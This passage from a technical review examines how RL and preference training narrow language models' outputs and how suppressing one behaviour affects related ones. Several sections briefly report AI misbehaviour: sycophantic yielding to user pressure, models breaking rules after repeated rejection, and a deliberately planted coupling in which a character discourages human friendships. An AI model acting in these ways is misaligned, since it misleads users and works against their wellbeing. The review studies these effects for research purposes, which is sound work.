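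The 10% mix also raised abstention on SelfAware, from 1% to 94% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 9% to 99% for its instruction-tuned version. Shi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But SelfAware contains only unanswerable questions, so a model that declined every factual question would score 100%. The solvable benchmarks were all quantitative, so maths training may have made the models too ready to abstain on other kinds of question. Roughly one in eight of the "unanswerable" training problems was also probably mislabelled, since a hand check found that o3-mini's edits were correct about 87% of the time.

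### Rare correct solutions

Abstention loses out because it earns nothing. A correct solution does earn a reward, but RL can make some correct solutions rarer too. The usual evidence for this is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

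and pass@k is the average of this over all problems. At k = 1 it is ordinary accuracy.

A base model might solve one problem with probability 0.30 and another with probability 0.02. After RL, it might solve the easier problem with probability 0.90 and never solve the harder one.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
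| 16 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.997 | 0.50 |

Accuracy nearly triples, but the base model solves more when each model gets seven or more attempts. Setting the trained model's success rate on the harder problem to zero is a simplification, because a softmax never gives any response a probability of exactly zero. At a success rate of 0.0001, the model would still have only a 2.5% chance of solving the problem in 256 attempts. A low pass@256 therefore shows that a solution has become too rare to appear in that many samples, not that training has erased it.

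Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover in real models. They took base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and compared them with versions that other researchers had trained by RL on maths problems. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them on every maths benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which contains undergraduate-level problems, the 32B base model was about 9% ahead with 128 attempts. The results were similar for code and for maths problems with images, though in those experiments the RL started from models that were already fine-tuned.

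Over one full RL run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Results for Qwen2.5-7B on Minerva suggest how both can happen together. After RL, the model solved more problems nearly every time, but there were also more problems it never solved.

One possible explanation for the fall in pass@k is a general loss of randomness, as in Huo and colleagues' work on GRPO. To test this, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lost randomness explains only part of the fall. Switching between six RL algorithms also made little difference.

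By contrast, SFT on solutions from a stronger model raised pass@k well above the base model's across the tested range of k. Such training can supply solutions that the model would hardly ever write on its own, whereas RL can only reinforce solutions that the model already samples.

### The dispute over lucky guesses

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any attempt ends in the right answer, however the model got there. With hundreds of attempts, lucky guesses can raise the score a great deal. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. The paper's starting model reached a pass@k of 1 on this set, given 8,192 attempts. A program that picked one of the 30 values at random on each attempt would hit the right one within 256 attempts 99.98% of the time.

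Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter measure in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. CoT-Pass@K counts a problem as solved only if at least one attempt has both the right answer and sound reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RL, and had a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, check each chain of reasoning several times. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead up to 1,024 attempts on the 2024 and 2025 exams of AIME, a hard school maths competition. The 2025 exam is the better test because it came out after the base model's training data ended.

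The trained model's advantage was weaker on other benchmarks. On MATH-500 and AMC23, the base model also found sound solutions within a few attempts, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement. These results also depend on the checker, which was itself derived from a reasoning model and may favour reasoning in that style. Wen and colleagues checked some of its hardest verdicts by hand and found it fairly reliable.

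GRPO provably favours sound reasoning on the training problems if sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does and the groups of samples are large. But this result concerns the total probability of sound reasoning, which can rise even as a rare sound solution disappears.

Dragoi and colleagues argue for a measure of reliability instead. Cover@τ is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. In the two-problem example, the base model's Cover@0.01 is 1 and the trained model's is 0.5. At τ = 0.5, the base model falls to 0 and the trained model stays at 0.5. Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of these values:

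pass@k = ∫₀¹ k × (1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ

For k = 1, all thresholds have equal weight. As k grows, the weight shifts to thresholds near zero, and the weighted average threshold is 1 / (k + 1). At k = 256 that is about 0.4%, so pass@256 mostly measures whether a model solves a problem at least once in a few hundred attempts.

On five kinds of maths problem that differed from the training problems, RL with GRPO raised the share of problems that the model solved in at least 80% of attempts from 1.1% to 12.0%, and the share it solved in at least 20% of attempts from 14.9% to 22.7%. On the probability problems, the starting model was still well ahead when the threshold was below 1% of attempts, but its lead was gone by 2.5%.

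Both replies weaken the idea that a base model reasons better because it scores higher at large k, but neither shows that rare correct solutions survive RL. A solution that appears in 2% of attempts is already below Cover@0.2's 20% threshold before training, so the metric cannot detect its loss.

Two findings suggest that luck does not explain everything. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved, those with an accuracy above zero but below 5%. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The crossover also appeared in code, where guessing almost never works because a program has to pass a set of tests.

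### How RL loses a solution that works

GRPO learns about a problem from a small group of sampled solutions. In Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, the key event is a group that changes the model but happens to contain no example of a rare correct solution. If every sample in a group is right, or every sample is wrong, GRPO makes no change, because no sample is above the group's average. Let s be the probability of a correct solution of any kind, ρ the probability of the rare kind, and N the size of the group. The chance of an update that misses the rare kind is

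(1 − ρ)^N − (s − ρ)^N − (1 − s)^N

The first term is the chance that no sample uses the rare solution. The other two remove the cases where all samples are correct or all are wrong. With s = 0.5 and ρ = 0.02, the result is 48% for groups of 2, 84% for groups of 8, 52% for groups of 32 and 8% for groups of 128. Very small groups often produce no update, and very large ones usually include the rare solution. Groups of 8, a common choice, are in the worst part of the range.

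A missed solution then tends to lose probability. In the simplified model that Plyusov and colleagues analyse, each option's logit changes by

Δz_i = η × p_i × (R_i − S)

where R_i is 1 for correct options in the group and 0 for everything else, and S is the total probability of the correct options in the group. A correct option outside the group gets the same R_i as a wrong one.

Suppose the common correct solution has a probability of 48%, the rare one 2% and a wrong answer 50%, and the group contains only the common solution and the wrong answer. With η = 0.2, one step raises the total probability of a correct solution from 50% to 52.4%, but lowers that of the rare solution from 2% to 1.994%. If the group had included the rare solution, its probability would have risen to 2.006%. Training repeats these small changes many times, and a solution that has become rarer is more likely to be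 missing from the next group. Unlike in the squeezing effect, the rare solution loses probability even though training penalises neither it nor anything like it.

Trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B show the same dependence on group size. The figures are averages over six maths benchmarks.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
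| GRPO, groups of 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |

With groups of 2, the trained model beat the base model on both measures, so RL does not always narrow what a model can solve. On benchmarks outside maths, however, the trained model's pass@256 was below the base model's 70.7% at every group size, and was 55.9% for groups of 8.

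Plyusov and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't rely on pass@k. They took a fixed set of correct solutions that were already unlikely under the base model and measured how much less likely they were under each trained model. The drop in probability was smallest for groups of 2 and largest for groups of 8. Because the test tracks specific solutions, lucky guesses by the base model during evaluation can't inflate the measured drop.

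Losing alternative solutions to the same problem can't be the only cause, however. Pass@k also fell during training on a maze task where each maze had exactly one correct path. The model must have lost the solutions to some mazes while getting better at others, as in the two-problem example.

### Preserving rare solutions

The remedy in *F-GRPO* is to give less weight to problems the model already solves often. It multiplies each update by (1 − share correct)^γ, where γ is usually 0.5. With γ at 0.5, a group with 7 of 8 samples correct gets 35% of its normal weight, and a group with 1 of 8 correct gets 94%. With groups of 8, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's pass@256 on maths from 64.1% to 70.3%, about the base model's level, and its pass@1 from 37.3% to 38.6%. Across three models and three RL methods, pass@256 rose in all nine cases, by 3.9 percentage points on average.

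Part of this gain comes from smaller updates. Plain GRPO, with its learning rate lowered to match the average size of the weighted updates, reached 69.2% on maths, achieving most of the improvement. Outside maths, the lower learning rate gained only 2.0 points, compared with 7.4 for the weighting, so the choice of which problems to learn from seems to matter more there.

A more direct approach is to give extra reward to unlikely correct solutions, but the results are mixed. In the comparison by Plyusov and colleagues, it raised pass@256 on maths to 69.1%. But when Dragoi and colleagues tested a method of this type on algebra problems, accuracy fell from the starting model's 49.7% to 44.0%, and Cover@τ was also lower than the starting model's at both 20% and 80%.

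*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng et al., 2026) replaces the RL algorithm with an evolution strategy, which adds random noise to the model's weights to make many slightly different copies, scores each copy on the task, and moves the weights towards the copies that did best. After training on GSM8K, GRPO left three models below their starting level on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. With the same amount of computation, the evolution strategy raised average accuracy and both pass@k measures above their starting level, but it raised accuracy less than GRPO did.

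The objection about guessing applies to one of these tests, GPQA, which is a multiple-choice exam with four options. A model guessing at random would pick the right option at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time, so a model could score lower just by becoming more consistent.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Rare solutions are one part of a broader loss of variety. Fine-tuned models also tend to write similar stories, use the same arguments and favour the same side of a contested question. Part of the explanation lies in the objective itself. For the KL-penalised objective, average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref), the best possible distribution has an exact form:

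π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for response y, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective equals β log Z − β × KL(π, π*), and since KL is never negative, the maximum is at π = π*.

If β is small, a reward difference that no user would notice can remove most of the variety in a model's answers. Suppose the reference model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, and the first has a reward 0.1 higher. With β at 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the first answer by exp(0.1 / 0.05), or about 7.4, which changes the shares to about 92% and 8%. With β at 0.5 they would be 65% and 35%, and with β at 0.01 the second answer's share would fall to 0.003%.

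If the rewards are equal, the shares stay at 60% and 40% whatever β is. The same applies to the rare solutions in dispute. Every correct answer gets a reward of 1, so at the optimum all correct solutions to a problem become more likely by the same factor and keep their proportions. For the harder problem in the earlier example, a β of 0.1 would raise the success rate from 2% to 99.8% without changing those proportions. So the formula does not predict that RL will lose rare correct solutions. Those losses must come from the way training approaches the optimum, including its use of small groups of samples, or from leaving out the KL term.

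Without the KL term, the objective has no unique optimum, because a model that always writes the same correct solution earns as much reward as one that alternates between ten. Results are mixed on whether restoring the term helps. Yue and colleagues added it with a β of 0.001 and found about the same accuracy but a much lower pass@128. Plyusov and colleagues tuned the coefficient and raised pass@256 on maths from 64.1% to 72.0%, but pass@256 outside maths stayed well below the base model's level.

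Rewards that come from human preferences rarely tie, so the exponential amplifies the differences between them. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out what happens when raters disagree. A standard reward model converts the share of raters who prefer one response, p, into a reward gap of log(p / (1 − p)). The optimum then multiplies the odds of the preferred response by (p / (1 − p))^(1/β). If 80% of people prefer one of two equally likely responses, a β of 0.1 raises their four-to-one preference to the tenth power, and the model would write the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time. The result also applies to DPO, which has the same optimum. Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1.

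Real training stops before the optimum, so measured probabilities are unlikely to reach 99.9999%, but training still pushes them in that direction. At the optimum, a four-to-one preference between two political positions would become a near certainty, as would a mild preference between two synonyms.

Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to the KL penalty doing two jobs with one coefficient. It rewards the model for spreading its probability widely, and it charges the model for responses that were unlikely under the reference. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the first job its own coefficient, α, and keeps β for the second. With two responses, the optimum becomes

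π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α)

where p is the share of raters who prefer y. If α equals β, this is ordinary DPO. If α is 1 and the reference treats both responses alike, the model gives the 80% answer 80% of the time.

Exaggerating the majority view somewhat can be better than matching the raters exactly, because it cancels out individual mistakes, as a majority vote does. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed with one another on 37% of pairs, and much of that disagreement is probably noise. Their method performed best with α between the two extremes. Raising the ordinary sampling temperature is a cruder alternative, because it flattens the probabilities for each token separately. At a temperature of 1.4, a DPO-trained model's stories broke down into strings of non-words.

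### Which training stage loses the variety

With OLMo 3, researchers can track output variety through a whole training pipeline. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* sampled 16 responses to each prompt from 7B versions of the model, on 15 tasks ranging from maths to story writing. It measured how much the responses differed in meaning, using a separate model that turns each text into a vector. OLMo 3's reasoning model (Think) and its chat model (Instruct) both went through SFT, DPO and RL, but on different data. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to RL.

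| Model | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | −7 | 93% |

The changes are in percentage points of the base model's variety. Neither SFT nor DPO has a fixed effect on variety. Think lost the most during SFT, when it was trained to imitate about 2.3 million reasoning traces from only two other models. This fits the rule that SFT pulls a model towards the distribution in its data, which was narrow here. There was then little variety left for DPO to remove.

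Instruct's figures need careful interpretation because its SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint rather than the base model. This second round of SFT, on broader data, recovered a median of 40% of the variety lost in the first. DPO then removed 23 points. The two pipelines run the same stages in the same order but differ in their data and in the model SFT started from, so comparing them does not show for certain which difference explains where the variety was lost.

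Making the Think models answer without reasoning first lowered their accuracy by as much as 32% but restored variety on almost no task, so the reasoning format did not cause the loss of variety.

RL-Zero's 93% is compatible with the finding that RL from a base model loses rare solutions, because the two results use different measures. If a solution that used to appear in 2% of attempts disappears, the average distance between 16 responses hardly changes, but pass@256 can drop sharply.

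The lost variety is mainly in meaning. On a story-writing task, Think's stories became more alike in meaning, with variety falling from 0.54 to 0.20, even as their variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A judge model still preferred them to the base model's stories more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept almost all of the base model's variety on this task but won only about half of its comparisons, as expected, since its training did not reward good stories.

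More variety is not always better, because some of the variety in a base model's responses comes from mistakes. On GSM8K, the base model was right on 56% of attempts and the Think model on 93%, yet every OLMo model solved 94% to 97% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. To separate real narrowing from the removal of mistakes, the researchers measured variety again among correct responses only. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was real narrowing. Only 38% remained on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, where the rest of the apparent loss came from the models making fewer mistakes.

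## How suppression spreads to related behaviours

Training can make a behaviour rarer even when that behaviour does not compete with the trained response for probability or affect the reward. This can happen when the model uses some of the same internal parts to produce two behaviours, because changing those parts to reduce one may also reduce the other.

### Directions in activation space

At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a vector of several thousand numbers, called its activations. To find a steering direction for a behaviour, researchers run the model on texts that bring out the behaviour and on similar texts that don't, average the activations over each set, and subtract the second average from the first. If the direction captures the behaviour, adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs makes the behaviour more common, and subtracting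 a multiple makes it rarer.

The cosine measures how closely two directions, a and b, agree:

cos(a, b) = ⟨a, b⟩ / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero.

Suppose two behaviours, A and B, each occur 50% of the time, and each one's logit is the inner product of the activations with a unit vector for that behaviour, a or b. Training then shifts the activations by 2 in the direction opposite to a. A's logit falls by 2, which reduces its rate to 12%. B's logit changes by −2 × cos(a, b). If the cosine is 0.6, B's rate falls to 23%, although training didn't target it. If the cosine is 0, B's rate stays at 50%, and if it is −0.6, B's rate rises to 77%.

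In a real model, a high cosine similarity between two directions is only a correlation. It describes the activations before training, and training may not move them along either direction. Steering changes the activations directly, so it gives causal evidence, but only about the effect of that particular change.

### Giving in to pressure and accepting evidence

Developers train models against sycophancy partly to stop them abandoning correct answers when a user objects. But a model should still change its answer when the user gives a good reason. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou et al., 2026) measured the two behaviours separately in two-turn conversations. If the model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?" The yielding rate is the share of correct answers the model then gave up. If the first answer was wrong, the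 model received a note with evidence for the right one, and the updating rate is the share of wrong answers it corrected.

The study used four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and four tasks: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), PopQA (facts about little-known people and things), EX-FEVER (claims to judge true or false) and AQuA (multiple-choice algebra). Before any training, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 70.5% of its correct answers under pressure and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones after a note. Qwen3-8B gave up far fewer of its correct answers (17.1%) and corrected 53.7% of its wrong ones.

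Ma and colleagues then ran DPO on pairs in which the preferred response keeps a correct answer under pressure. Three of the four models yielded less on all four tasks, but in 9 of those 12 model-task cases they also updated less when the note was presented as neutral reference text, as the user's own claim, or both. In five of the nine cases, updating fell by more than 10 percentage points in at least one of these forms. In the other four it fell by about 5 points or less, and some of those falls amount to one or two answers because TruthfulQA's test set has only 120 questions. On Qwen3-8B, the training raised yielding on all four tasks, by 4.5 to 17.4 points.

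The trade-off also appeared with other kinds of training. SFT on only the preferred responses reduced updating in 9 of the 13 cases where it reduced yielding. DPO meant to increase updating also increased yielding in 7 of the 13 cases where it worked.

### Whether shared components explain the trade-off

To look for a common cause, Ma and colleagues scored each neuron and each attention head (a part that moves information between tokens) by its contribution to each behaviour. The score for a component with activation v is the average of

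(v with the follow-up message − v without it) × ∂m/∂v

where m is the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the right answer and a wrong one. On TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the top 50 neurons for yielding were also among the top 50 for updating, depending on the model. Across all tasks the overlap was 38% to 90%, while two random selections would share less than 0.03%. The steering directions for the two behaviours had average cosines between 0.40 and 0.84.

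These figures are correlational, and random selection is an easy baseline to beat. Each steering direction is the difference between activations with a follow-up message and activations without one, so both directions include the general effect of receiving a follow-up message. A neutral message such as "Thanks, please go on" would have been a stricter baseline. The component ranking also ignores sign, so a neuron can count as shared even if it pushes towards the right answer in one case and away from it in the other.

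Some of the evidence is causal. When the researchers copied the activations of the top 5,000 components from a run with a follow-up message into a run without one, they reproduced 63% to 85% of the change in m on PopQA. Random sets of components reproduced almost none. This shows that the components matter for each behaviour separately, but as Ma and colleagues point out, it doesn't test whether the behaviours share a mechanism. Switching off only the shared components and measuring both rates would be a more direct test.

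If shared neurons cause the trade-off, updating should fall most where the overlap is largest. The table gives the overlap among the top 5,000 neurons and the changes, in percentage points, after DPO against yielding. Updating is measured as the rate of updating after a neutral note.

| Model and task | Shared neurons | Yielding | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA | 43% | −41.9 | +9.6 |
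| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 44% | −26.6 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AQuA | 66% | −25.9 | −18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, EX-FEVER | 71% | −32.9 | −53.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B, PopQA | 47% | −41.6 | −3.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B, TruthfulQA | 59% | −16.7 | −2.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B, EX-FEVER | 78% | −5.3 | −5.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B, AQuA | 80% | −4.2 | +1.9 |

The Llama results match the prediction exactly. In Gemma, updating rose slightly on the task with the most overlap, which doesn't fit the prediction. But yielding barely fell on that task, so the Gemma result is a weak test.

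There are also simpler explanations. EX-FEVER has only two possible answers, so giving up a right answer and correcting a wrong one both mean switching to the other answer, and a model that learns to switch less will do less of both. The training data may matter even more. In the data used to train the model not to yield, every preferred response keeps the first answer, so the examples are as consistent with "never change your answer" as with "never change it without evidence".

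The results of training on both kinds of pairs together support this second explanation. Joint training lowered Llama-3.1-8B's yielding on EX-FEVER by 26.4 points, and updating after a neutral note rose by 0.9 points instead of falling by 53.7. Shared components therefore don't make the trade-off unavoidable, at least in this model. But in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and task, joint training still made one behaviour worse while improving another, perhaps because the gradients of the two objectives conflict.

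Ma and colleagues also tried to separate the behaviours by steering. They subtracted from each behaviour's steering direction the component that lay along the other's. After this, 10 of 36 settings improved updating without increasing yielding, up from 5. The test covered only TruthfulQA, and several of the gains amount to a single question.

### Refusal and the detection of injected concepts

Refusal training may also suppress a model's ability to report changes to its own activations. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, mainly using Gemma3-27B. They made a vector for each of 500 concepts by taking the model's activations on a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activations for 100 unrelated words.

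In each trial, the researchers tell the model that they may inject a "thought" into its activations and ask whether it detects one. In some trials they add a concept vector at a middle layer, multiplied by a chosen strength, and in control trials they add nothing. A judge model then decides whether the response claims a detection. A claim counts as a true detection if there was an injection and a false detection otherwise. Naming the concept is less informative than detecting it, since adding a "bread" vector could make the model write "bread" even if it noticed nothing unusual.

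The researchers then ablated refusal. They found a refusal direction r by comparing activations on harmful and harmless instructions, and removed most of that direction from the activations h at each layer:

h′ = h − w × (⟨h, r⟩ / ‖r‖²) × r

where w sets how much to remove. The table shows the effect at an injection strength of 2.

| Version of Gemma3-27B | True detections | False detections | Difference |
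|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | about 40% | 42.3% | about −2 |
| Chat model | 10.8% | 0.0% | +10.8 |
| Chat model with refusal ablated | 63.8% | 7.3% | +56.5 |

The two chat models differ only in the ablation, so the ablation caused the difference in their results. Similar ablations helped in four other models, with the largest gains in true minus false detections ranging from 14.6 points for OLMo-3.1-32B to 58.2 for Gemma. OLMo's average gain was negligible at a strength of 2. Removing a random direction of the same size gave no gain in most settings, so the effect is specific to refusal.

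The direction that separates the concepts Gemma detects from those it misses has a cosine of only −0.09 with the refusal direction, yet intervening on one direction has a large effect. The sycophancy study, by contrast, found high cosines but no direct evidence of a shared cause.

Macar and colleagues also checked this with preference training. They ran DPO on five chat models with about 1,000 pairs in which the preferred response affirms having some functional counterpart to internal states and the rejected response denies it. Detection improved in all five models while false detections stayed near zero. Training on pairs whose preferred response was worded tentatively had no effect. Emotional wording in the preferred response increased claims of detection but also sharply increased false detections. The content of the denial therefore seems to matter more than the style of the response.

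### Post-training also enables detection

Base models are not better at detecting injections than models with refusal training, even if that training suppresses detection. Gemma's base model reports a detection about 40% of the time whether or not there was an injection, so its reports don't indicate whether one occurred. OLMo-3.1-32B's base and SFT checkpoints also produce many false detections. Its DPO checkpoint is the first to produce almost no false detections while still producing some true ones.

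Comparing checkpoints can't show which part of DPO is responsible, because the data and the loss change together. So the researchers trained the SFT checkpoint on 5,000 preference pairs in several ways.

| Training on top of OLMo's SFT checkpoint | True minus false detections |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 points |
| Ordinary DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without a reference model | +12.8 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected swapped at random | +0.6 |
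| DPO with every pair reversed | −21.8 |
| SFT on the preferred responses | −13.5 |
| SFT on the preferred responses with a KL penalty | −15.6 |

These runs are causal evidence that the contrast between better and worse responses produces the ability, at least in OLMo. Raising DPO's β from 0.1 to 0.5 removed the gain, so the result is sensitive to settings. In Gemma, DPO on the base model reached at most +4.6 points, compared with +38.2 for the official chat model at the same injection strength of 4, so other parts of Gemma's training must also contribute.

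Post-training can both suppress detection and enable it, because a model can report injections less often while getting better at telling whether one occurred. At an injection strength of 2, post-training cut how often Gemma claims a detection after an injection from about 40% to 10.8%, which is suppression by the definition used for behaviour rates. Before post-training, Gemma could not tell trials with an injection from trials without one. Afterwards it could, and it made no false claims of detection, but it had also gained a strong habit of answering "no".

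The model's internal features support this account. Macar and colleagues found "gate features" that promote the answer "No" and become less active after an injection. This pattern is much weaker in the base model, but it remains when refusal is ablated. Restoring the top 200 gates to their normal activity during injected trials cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%, which is causal evidence that detection depends on these gates becoming less active.

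Whether refusal training created the habit of denial is less certain. Ablation shows what the refusal direction does in the finished model, not which training data gave it that role. In one OLMo experiment, the gap between true and false detections was 11.5 points without safety data in DPO and 14.4 points with it. If that data were suppressing detection, removing it should have widened the gap. The experiment doesn't settle the question, because the model may have learned its denials earlier, during SFT.

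Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a prompt alone can undo much of the denial. They injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B early in the conversation and removed the injection before asking about it. With a plain prompt, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the prompt included an explanation of how a model could access its earlier internal states, those probabilities rose to 0.8% and 39.9%. The signal for "yes" was strong in the middle-to-late layers but faded in the last two or three.

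Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer three explanations for the fading but do not test them. Post-training may penalise unusual claims about oneself, such claims may be rare in pretraining text, or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model answers "no" by default. Prompting has no consistent effect across models. The same explanatory text lowered the balanced accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing.

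Researchers also disagree about whether the behaviour counts as introspection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite work by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel in which models could not reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a matching change to their input. The models may have detected that something was odd without any special access to their own states. That would change the description of what refusal suppresses, but not the measured effect of ablating refusal.

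### Calmer models that correct fewer errors

A side effect can go unnoticed if nobody measures the behaviour it damages. For example, every fine-tune in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* made Gemma-3-27B misbehave less after repeated rejection. The researchers also introduced an error into one step of a solution to a GSM8K problem and tested whether each model could still repair it. The changes below are in percentage points relative to the starting model.

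| Fine-tune | Misbehaviour after rejection | Wrong steps repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Calm narration of solutions, with error review | −18.5 | +3.3 to +5.5 |
| Neutral narration, with error review | −16.3 | about 0 |
| Calm narration, no error review | −11.7 | −2.0 to −3.2 |
| Training towards a joyful character | −29.2 | −5.2 |
| Documents presenting failure as normal | −39.1 | −22.7 |

The joyful character also caught only 24.5% of planted errors, while the starting model caught 40.5%. These last two fine-tunes would have looked like the best of the five if judged on misbehaviour alone.

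One possible explanation is that a single internal signal, roughly that things are going badly, prompts a model both to break rules and to check its work. Consistent with this, only the two damaging fine-tunes clearly reduced the extra misbehaviour caused by rejection, as opposed to misbehaviour in general. But other results count against it. Rejection did not change the starting model's ability to correct errors. Steering along a desperation direction changed misbehaviour about as much as steering along a random one, although the steering was weak. The model trained on documents about failure wrongly flagged 21% of correct solutions, up from 10%, so it had not simply stopped doubting its work.

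The fine-tunes also differed in subject matter. All three narration fine-tunes were trained on GSM8K solutions, the same kind of problem as in the repair test, while the two damaging ones were trained on other material and may have lost some skill at checking maths for that reason alone. Each fine-tune was also a single training run, so the link between lower misbehaviour and worse error correction is a correlation across a few models.

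The effect of the review episodes, 1,500 examples in which the model finds and fixes an error, is better established. Adding them to calm narration turned a small loss in repairs into a gain across several seeds. Examples of the behaviour at risk protected it, as they did in joint training on yielding and updating.

### When training one behaviour raises another

Related behaviours can also increase together. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, created links between behaviours on purpose. They first trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B on documents about fictional characters, mixed with ordinary web text. One character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. This training barely changed the models' behaviour. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the character's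 two behaviours, such as the rubber-duck style.

The other behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of responses, across three characters and both models. It stayed at 0% after either stage of training alone, which is causal evidence that the documents created the link. The link was also fairly specific. When Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on a similar behaviour that the documents didn't mention, such as a love of cats instead of owls, the other behaviour appeared in at most 10% of responses. Each rate comes from only 10 questions, each answered 10 times, so the percentages are rough, but the contrast with the controls is large.

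Links between behaviours can also form a chain. The researchers added documents about a second character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. After fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of responses, although no document paired whisky with rubber ducks.

A shared direction does not fully explain these couplings. Steering the model towards one behaviour also brought out the other, at peak rates of 60% to 90% of responses depending on the character. Peak rates were still 60% to 80% after the researchers removed the other behaviour's direction from the steering vector. The model may have linked the behaviours through the character they belong to, which can happen without their directions overlapping.

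### What would predict the sign

Couplings and the spread of suppression may be the same effect, produced by training in opposite directions. If two behaviours tend to move together, training one up or down moves the other the same way. If they oppose each other, as refusal and detection seem to, strengthening one weakens the other. In the simple model with one direction per behaviour, the sign of the side effect is the sign of the trained change multiplied by the sign of the cosine between the two directions.

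The cosine does not reliably predict whether changing one behaviour will affect another. Refusal affected detection even though their cosine was near zero, and removing the overlap did not eliminate the couplings. A more direct test is to steer or prompt the model towards the planned change before training and measure the other behaviour. This correctly predicted the direction of the effect for all three of Hahm and colleagues' characters. Prompts that asked for one behaviour brought out the other in 45% to 56% of responses on average, and in none from the model that had not seen the documents. Steering worked only at certain layers and strengths, which a developer would have to choose without knowing the correct result in advance.

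None of these studies shows that such a test predicts losses as well as gains. Ma and colleagues steered only on TruthfulQA, where DPO against yielding never lowered updating by more than 3 points, so their results can't show whether steering would have predicted the large loss on EX-FEVER.

The link may also be weaker in one direction. Hahm and colleagues first trained their models to stop showing the unwanted behaviour, such as discouraging friendships, and then fine-tuned them on the wanted one. The models learned the wanted behaviour, and the unwanted one stayed at 0%, but this does not prove that the link is gone. They also measured the wanted behaviour only after training it directly, so they could have missed a temporary weakening caused by the first round of training.

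Whether training weakens or strengthens a related behaviour depends both on how the starting model represents the two behaviours and on whether the training examples show when each is appropriate. Llama-3.1-8B had the same shared neurons on EX-FEVER whichever training pairs the researchers used, but updating fell by 53.7 points when the pairs covered only pressure and rose slightly when they also covered evidence.

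## Whether a suppressed behaviour is still in the model

Fine-tuning can make a behaviour rare without erasing it, and a new prompt or a little more training could then bring it back. Its return would be welcome if the behaviour is solving maths problems, but not if it is cheating that someone tried to train away.

### Three tests for erasure

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read information from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds after fine-tuning, the information is still there, though the model may not use it. Researchers need to compare the probe's score with the score of one trained on a model that never had the ability, because a probe can often predict the answer from traces of the input text that any network would carry. If the probe fails, that is weak evidence that fine-tuning erased the information, since it may now be in a form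 the probe can't read.

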